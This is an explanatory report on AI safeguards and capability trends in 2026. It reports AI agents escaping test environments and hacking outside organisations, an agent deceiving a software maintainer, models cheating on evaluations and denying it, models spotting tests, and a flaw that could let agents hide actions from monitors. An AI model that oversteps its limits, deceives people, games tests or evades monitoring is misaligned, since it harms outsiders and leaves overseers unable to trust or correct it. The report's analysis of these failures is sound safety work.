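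Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to safeguard because users can switch off any monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals. On cyber tasks, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on closed models can therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. AISI argues that they are still worth having because the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

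### Agents that got out

The safeguards that confine agents held up less well over the year. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

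AISI describes an incident of its own in its *Incident Report*. OpenAI had another escape in September. The table shows how long each incident took to come to light.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks |
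| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some training for two weeks |
| Agents in AISI's tests target outsiders | 25–28 July | AISI noticed on 28 July | AISI stopped all the runs within an hour |
| An OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | 20 September | OpenAI reported it within days | OpenAI paused training for 11 days |

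People usually acted quickly once they knew about a failure, but they were sometimes slow to discover it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its breaches about three months after the earliest one happened.

AISI's account is the most useful for understanding why the layers failed. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

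In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, as Scientific American also reported.

We shouldn't treat these figures as a product's failure rate. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find the limits of what the models could do. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agents to believe they couldn't solve them within the rules. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, and some later agents used things an earlier one had left behind. AISI also couldn't be sure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

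But the incident is a good example of a shared flaw. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would stay within the task, so it didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, restrict their internet access, or set up live monitoring designed for the test. All three possible protections were missing when the assumption proved wrong. An alert from AISI's general security monitoring eventually exposed the activity. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

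It has since begun restricting internet access in its cyber tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Those changes address the faults AISI found, but it won't know whether they are enough until a more capable agent tests them.

### Promises and pauses

Developers' own rules are meant to stop them from building or releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such rules in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most contain if-then commitments, under which the company will add protections, withhold the model or stop developing it if tests show that it has a certain dangerous ability.

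These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing the models. But unlike rules in aviation and nuclear power, the commitments typically don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. No standard outside audit checks whether companies keep them, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

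A company can also change its rules. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes a pause less likely in a close race, which is when pessimists think one would matter most. Anthropic might still pause, since it did stop some training that summer.

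OpenAI has paused training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it suspended some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it to agents that had probed government websites. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes it to the research model that got onto the internet through a configuration error.

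OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That is some evidence that the monitoring worked, but it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

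In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported more problems, which they had found in an outside review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The failures were therefore much more widespread than the few famous incidents suggest, although we know this partly because OpenAI went back and looked for them.

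In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is probably the best example in 2026 of a developer's internal checks working as optimists hope, because OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model. But people can be exposed to a model without its release, as when agents working inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face.

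### Laws and outside evaluators

Laws can stop a company from quietly dropping its precautions when they become expensive. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce them. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. More than two dozen had signed it by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta.

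In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from the states. California requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and has rules on reporting incidents. Illinois and New York have passed their own laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can take them to court for breaking it.

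Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge what the new laws had achieved, and they finished their work before the EU's enforcement powers began. The early laws deal mostly with transparency. They should make it harder for a company to conceal a danger, but they may do less about a danger it hasn't noticed. For example, under a duty to report incidents, other developers could have learned of Anthropic's breaches sooner only if Anthropic had already known about them.

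Outside evaluators are meant to find problems that developers miss or would rather not publish, but they depend on tests that AI models can sometimes cheat on. In July, AISI reported that all five of the leading models it had checked had cheated in its cybersecurity tests. Most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A tester who trusted the scores would overestimate the models' skill, and asking the models whether they had cheated would seldom reveal the mistake.

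The opposite error, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do, could be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could allow a dangerous ability to go unnoticed until after release. Models can also do badly on purpose when instructed to, but by December 2025 AISI had not caught one doing so unprompted. A year later, AISI warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

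The public also needs to be able to check evaluators' methods. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House has announced a framework for testing the most advanced models but decided not to publish it. Secrecy may stop developers from preparing their models for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how meaningful a pass is.

### Laboratories and alert defenders

If a model does give somebody dangerous advice, that person still has to carry it out. Biological weapons are the standard example, because making them requires practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge. Controls on the necessary materials are another obstacle.

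In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how much practical skill matters. They split 153 novices into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet, then asked them to carry out a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the internet group. The difference was one person and could easily be chance.

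The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Only nine people completed the series, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. We also cannot infer from it what the more capable models of late 2026 would do.

AISI found larger effects in a different kind of study. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. This is compatible with the trial, because writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. The heavier users may have been more determined, so comparing them with lighter users doesn't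 show how much the AI helped.

The need for practical skill is a useful obstacle because it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a filter. A clever jailbreak doesn't make anyone better at growing cells. The two could still share a weakness if AI became good enough to guide a novice through each step. Bengio and colleagues think it is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold people back.

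This protection is weaker against cyberattacks, since an agent that can write malicious code can usually also run it. Security teams and careful users have to stop these attacks instead. In AISI's incident, one person refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Neither needed special knowledge of AI, and AISI still recommends ordinary security practices as the best response.

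Defenders may struggle to keep this up as attacks increase. June testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that attackers might have the initiative in the short term, because AI can find and exploit weaknesses faster than tired security teams can fix them.

OpenAI's own tests showed how slow repairs can be. Its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger. Everyone who uses Brotli still has to install the update. AI helped the defenders in this case because OpenAI reported the flaw its agents had found.

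### Two readings of the same year

Pessimists can reasonably say that the protections failed repeatedly in 2026. Agents from two of the leading developers broke into other organisations, and agents in a government institute's tests targeted members of the public. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the July attack, but another escape followed in September. Its agents got out again when it then tested its defences.

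This reading leaves out the conditions in which many of the failures happened. AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and 112 of its 122 runs still stayed within bounds. It also leaves out the attempts that protections stopped, which nobody has counted. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more, even if its agents behave no worse than before.

Optimists can point out that people found the failures, contained them and changed their practices before anyone suffered grave harm. OpenAI twice gave up training time and then shelved a product. AISI published its own mistakes so that other testers could avoid them. Mechanize's founders and LeCun expect safety to improve in roughly this way.

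That account is accurate about the incidents we know of, but it leaves out how people discovered them. OpenAI identified its own agents only after their victim disclosed the attack, and alert strangers helped stop AISI's agents. The account also cannot include failures that nobody has found.

The good outcome may also be partly due to the AI's limits. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a real loss of control. The agents in AISI's tests were trying to complete a task rather than do as much damage as possible, and they did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Protections that were only just good enough against these agents might not have stopped more capable ones determined to cause harm.

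## Are AI capabilities growing faster than the protections?

Protections that were barely adequate for the agents of 2026 will stay adequate only if they improve about as fast as the agents do. This would be easy to check if researchers scored both every year. They have several yearly series for capabilities, all flawed, but only scattered comparisons for protections, most covering one kind of attack or one developer. As a result, nobody can compare the two rates in the same units.

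### Time horizons

The best-known measure of capability is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may take much less than five hours to complete a task of that length, but it fails about half the time, so people can't rely on it for such tasks.

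AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the pace as a doubling every four months. Over a year, the first pace makes a horizon a little less than four times as long, and the second makes it eight times as long.

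Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have hardly improved on the old one or might already have far exceeded her year-end forecast. The range is wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Few of those tasks are very long, and for the long ones METR had often guessed how long people would need instead of timing them.

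The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the times people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

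Equal proportional increases in task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some past growth less impressive, but not the latest growth, because the leading models are well beyond 30 minutes.

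*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needed judgement. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it cannot check a choice of research direction.

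### A company that sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

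In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the rule of thumb that about five of these points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double roughly every four months, much like METR's trend. The rule comes from the models that METR tested, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

An industry-wide index can hide one company that is speeding up. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn and published their findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering everything else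 they had seen, most of the METR staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR estimates that AI itself may be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the acceleration by increasing its training compute (the processing power used to train models) at a faster rate.

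Anthropic's acceleration may have other explanations. Naam thinks much of it came from catching up with rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a second-hand summary, says METR's figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

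Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said revealing what was behind the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That fear is reasonable, but the most important recent evidence for acceleration is therefore a judgement that readers must take on trust.

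### Three hours or sixteen minutes

OpenAI has published more about how AI performs in its own research, though nobody outside the company has checked the figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam uses the same company's data to argue that AI is far weaker than the forecasts assume. He estimates that the longest tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after correcting for faulty tools and badly specified tasks. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. On METR's tests early in the year, a model reached four hours at the same success rate.

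OpenAI's agents can do nearly half of its three-hour tasks, but people can count on them only for tasks of about 15 minutes. Which figure matters depends on the use. Researchers and attackers can try several agents and throw away the failures, but a monitor that misses one dangerous action in five is a poor protection. Unreliable AI may therefore help people who build or attack systems sooner than it helps people who guard them.

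Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. He calculates that estimates based on the index are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work, a gap of about five doublings. If the horizon for real work grew as fast as the horizon on tests, it would reach today's estimates in about 20 months. If it grows more slowly, the forecasts become less accurate every month, so the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap.

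However, four months is a short period for measuring growth, and OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If the tasks keep getting harder, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

### What has happened to protections

Resistance to jailbreaks has improved most clearly. In the AI Security Institute's tests on biological misuse, described earlier, the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak rose about fortyfold between two systems released six months apart. That is faster than any of the capability trends.

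Extending that line into the future would be a mistake, because two systems are too few to show a trend. Resistance depends mainly on the developer's effort, so a company that starts taking a threat seriously can make one large improvement without being able to repeat it the next year. We also can't infer much from the result about cyberattacks or agents that escape.

Companies are putting more people onto safety work. OpenAI's staff recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. This is the closest figure to a growth rate for protections, but it measures effort, and nobody knows how much each extra week improves safety.

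There is no comparable series for alignment, and individual results conflict. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in one independent comparison, but Mowshowitz calls it "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, whether or not the user wanted it. If he is right, its low rate of cheating may partly reflect that skill. Such cases will be harder to spot if AI becomes harder to monitor, as the AI Security Institute has warned.

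Outside checks are slow compared with how fast AI models improve. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, which it had not released. The four-month delay is about as long as the time horizon takes to double.

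The same threshold shows how hard a rule can be to apply when measurements are uncertain, because a promise to add safeguards at a certain point works only if the company can tell when it gets there. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic conceded in the private version of its report that the true factor might exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a comment from Cotra, who now thinks that Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

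Evaluators may soon be able to work faster. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI is also allowing some form of embedded evaluators, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Both companies still decide how much access evaluators get.

Protections based on restricted access last only until open models catch up, a delay that the AI Security Institute put at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If AI progress speeds up, open developers might stay the same number of months behind. Defenders would then have as much time as they do now, but would face a larger jump in ability when open models caught up. Alternatively, open developers might stay the same distance behind in ability, in which case doubling the pace of progress would halve the delay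 to between two and three and a half months.

### When AI does the research

Automating AI research, unlike automating most jobs, could change how fast AI improves, so forecasts depend heavily on it. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this would weaken protections at the same time. People would understand less of the research, since AI would do more of it and leave them less time to review the results. They would also have less time to respond to each new ability. Much of this could happen inside companies before the public saw any of the models.

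The report comes from a July 2025 workshop where participants kept talking past each other because they imagined the process differently. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities.

In the *explosion* model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times as productive. Each improvement helps to overcome the obstacles to the next. In the *fizzle* model, AI also does more and more of the research, but further progress becomes so hard that capabilities level off early.

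When AI speeds up AI research, new generations can arrive faster and faster or more and more slowly. Suppose each generation makes research three times as fast, but the next generation takes twice as much research to build. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 8, 5 and 4 months, and any number of generations would fit into three years. Now suppose each generation makes research only twice as fast, and the next takes three times as much research. The first four generations then take 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months. An observer who knew only that AI was doing more of the research every year could not tell which was happening.

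The third model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made 80% of the work of AI research ten times faster, that part would take 8% of the original time. The other 20% would take as long as before, so the whole job would take 28% of the original time, making research about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20% would remain, so research could be at most 5 times faster.

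| Share of the work AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times overall | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters much more than further gains in speed. This could explain why Anthropic's staff report being about 12 times as productive with AI while the company's progress has only doubled. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster, all the work together would go twice as fast, and however much faster that 55% became, the total speedup could never exceed about 2.2 times. METR regards the staff's estimates as very weak evidence, so this calculation shows only that the two numbers can be compatible. Thomas Kwa of METR has used similar reasoning about Anthropic's coding figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with his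 assumptions.

In the *expanding pie* model, people keep finding new work that progress requires and AI can't yet do, so research may go very fast but still needs them. OpenAI's figures give this some support. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and somebody has to decide what those agents should do.

The agents' uneven results also fit Amdahl's law. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's specialists said the main ideas behind its latest Astra models had come mostly from people. But the part of the work that still needs people is shrinking, and one of the researchers doubted that he would remain a better judge of ideas than AI for long. METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next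 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding and changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the study.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies this kind of feedback loop, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. That would require more capable AI to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research, and the research to make AI more capable again.

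Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link has become much stronger. He has changed his mind less about the second, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. A doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the strongest claims about that bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still become serious later. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", which is sensible because a shortage of computing power that first appears at five times the old pace would not be visible at twice the pace.

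Amdahl's law also applies to protections. Suppose finding and writing a security repair takes 40% of the time, and getting people to test and install it takes the other 60%. If AI makes the technical part ten times faster, the whole repair becomes only about 1.6 times faster. The same AI might make research 3.6 times faster, as in the earlier example. These shares are illustrative, but human steps like testing and installation probably slow protections more than they slow research inside an AI company.

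Optimists can point to slow steps in the growth of capabilities too. Toner and colleagues note that an AI trained to do AI research might need a lot of new data, or a lot of trial and error, before it became good at manufacturing or biology. That would create a delay between automation inside the AI companies and large effects outside them, and governments could use that time. Participants disagreed about how long the delay would be. It would be shortest for cyberattacks, because they require skills close to those AI research already needs.

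### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, describes its scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. In the ending the writers thought more likely, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. They saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the takeoff, though one of them, Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date later by the time they published.

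Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put reality several months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario also had AI completing tasks that take people months by about now, and Naam thinks that is more than 100 times longer than the tasks AI can complete in real research.

Both comparisons can be right because they measure different things. AI might double a company's pace by doing thousands of short tasks under supervision, long before anyone could leave it to work on a project alone for months. But the scenario depends on both the speedup and the autonomy. Its explosion begins when AI can do the coding by itself, and there is much better evidence that AI speeds people up than that it can replace them.

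The recent data has still made many forecasters more worried. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, and Cotra has said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones notes that most people who fear such risks still expect them in a few years, not a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor remain among the least worried, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

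These trends support the pessimists' expectation that AI will be much more capable by 2028, at least at tasks whose results a computer can check. An optimist who assumes that the danger will stay constant, as Anna did in the earlier example, is therefore relying on protections to keep improving quickly. There is evidence to support this for biological safeguards at companies that work hard on them, but little comparable evidence for monitoring, outside evaluation or the defences of ordinary organisations.

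The trends give much weaker support for an intelligence explosion in 2027. That forecast holds only if AI takes over the parts of research where it now does worst, and computing power does not run short when it does. Even if both happened, time horizons and index points would not show what goals the resulting systems had, so anyone nearly certain of catastrophe still has to rely on the argument about alignment.

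## What have studies found to be the source of the disagreement?

People who have read about the same incidents and trends still estimate the risk at anywhere from almost zero to near certainty. Researchers have looked for the reason by having opponents argue for weeks, comparing what podcast guests say about AI, and surveying AI experts. None of them asked directly whether optimists and pessimists disagree about today's protections or about where AI is heading, but each study provides some evidence.

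### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Lohn took his example of the sceptics and the "concerned" group from this study.

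Each group had 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. Everyone in the concerned group was such an expert. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had suggested some of these experts, and others came through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

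The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
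| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The risk estimates hardly moved, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one or two people can shift it. Small shifts are also common when scholars collaborate with their opponents on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scholars, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

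The two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people at most cognitive work this century, and both thought it likely. Dividing each group's median final risk estimate by its median probability of such AI gives the risk once it exists, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Dividing medians is crude, and it assumes that all the risk comes from AI of this kind. But disagreement about whether such AI will arrive by 2100 can't explain the gap between the groups' risk estimates.

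The two groups disagreed enormously about what would happen after AI surpassed humans at most cognitive work. The sceptics' answers imply that humans will go on shaping the future until 2450, more than three centuries after that point. FRI isn't sure why they expected such a long delay. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. Both reasons are limits on AI's capabilities, but humans could also stay in charge by keeping very capable AI under control. The date alone doesn't show which of these the sceptics had in mind.

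The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are close, but they cover major falls in population and very low well-being as well as existential catastrophe. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. So most of the harm they expected must either come later or be less severe than existential catastrophe.

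FRI confirms that the concerned group expected most of the risk to come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over time. The sceptics were optimistic about this century but not necessarily about later ones, and many found their own forecasts worryingly high.

### Four sources of the gap

FRI names four main questions on which the groups differed:

- How long will AI take to become far more capable than humans in all relevant domains?
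- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will it remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living human?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

How long AI takes to surpass people is purely a question about where AI is heading. How often it develops dangerous goals is mainly a question about what training does to future systems, which is also the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Someone who counts alignment training as a protection could classify part of the disagreement about dangerous goals as a disagreement about protections, but both groups were forecasting how training would work on systems nobody had built.

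How hard it would be for AI to kill everyone depends partly on how powerful AI becomes and partly on practical obstacles, such as how widely people are scattered over the Earth. These obstacles are protections, and most already exist. Society's response consists entirely of future protections. A sceptic who expects governments to act firmly after the first serious disaster can still think they are doing too little now.

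The final risk estimates differed by a factor of about 170. Several moderate differences can produce a gap that large. As an illustration, if the four questions contributed equally and their effects multiplied, the groups would need to differ by a factor of only about 3.6 on each. Even if they then settled their dispute about protections by agreeing completely about society's response, their estimates would still be 46 times apart.

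FRI also found that developments people could observe by 2030 explained little of the gap, which suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about later decades. However, FRI ran the study within weeks of GPT-4's release, when no participant had seen AI agents break out of a test environment and attack another company. The study therefore can't show how such failures affect people's trust in protections.

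The choice of participants is another limitation. FRI recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much experts in general disagree. Most of the sceptics were professional generalists with a forecasting record, while the concerned participants were all specialists. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of a person's views about AI from the effect of their training.

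### What podcast guests contradict each other about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, most of whom had never argued with each other. The study used language models to extract what guests concluded about AI's risks, and why, from almost every episode between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

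The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, to check whether one person could hold both. They labeled 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs incompatible, compared with only 36.9% of pairs about AI's effect on jobs and 25.7% of pairs about its effect on human relationships.

This is evidence against the idea that optimists and pessimists are merely talking about different things. But 82% is probably too high, because Koçak and colleagues designed this step to miss as few disagreements as possible, and short conclusions often omit the period they cover. For example, they count LeCun's view that the risks are manageable as contradicting Yampolskiy's view that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but someone could believe both that people will manage the risks for the next century and that nobody can guarantee safety for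 ever.

For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the specific claims that clashed. They labeled a clash a *root* disagreement if it would remain even after the speakers settled their other differences. The table shows how often each kind of claim appeared in the arguments and how often it was the root of a disagreement. The examples come from guests in the study.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share of claims | Share of root disagreements |
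|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Untestable claims are speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

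Only about a ninth of the root disagreements are about values, which fits FRI's finding that the groups differed mainly in what they expected to happen. Optimists and pessimists both want humanity to survive. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models also inferred missing claims from the rest of each argument, but they may have missed some.

Facts were much less prominent in the disagreements than in the arguments, but the guests didn't necessarily agree about them. If one guest talks about jet engines and another about computer bugs, their facts don't contradict each other, though each might dispute the other's in a real conversation.

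These categories don't match the distinction between existing protections and AI's trajectory. The 19.0% classed as disagreement about facts isn't all about existing protections, because a "fact" here can be anything about the present or past, including the history of aviation. Causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the total, but many of the causal claims are about whether a protection can work at all.

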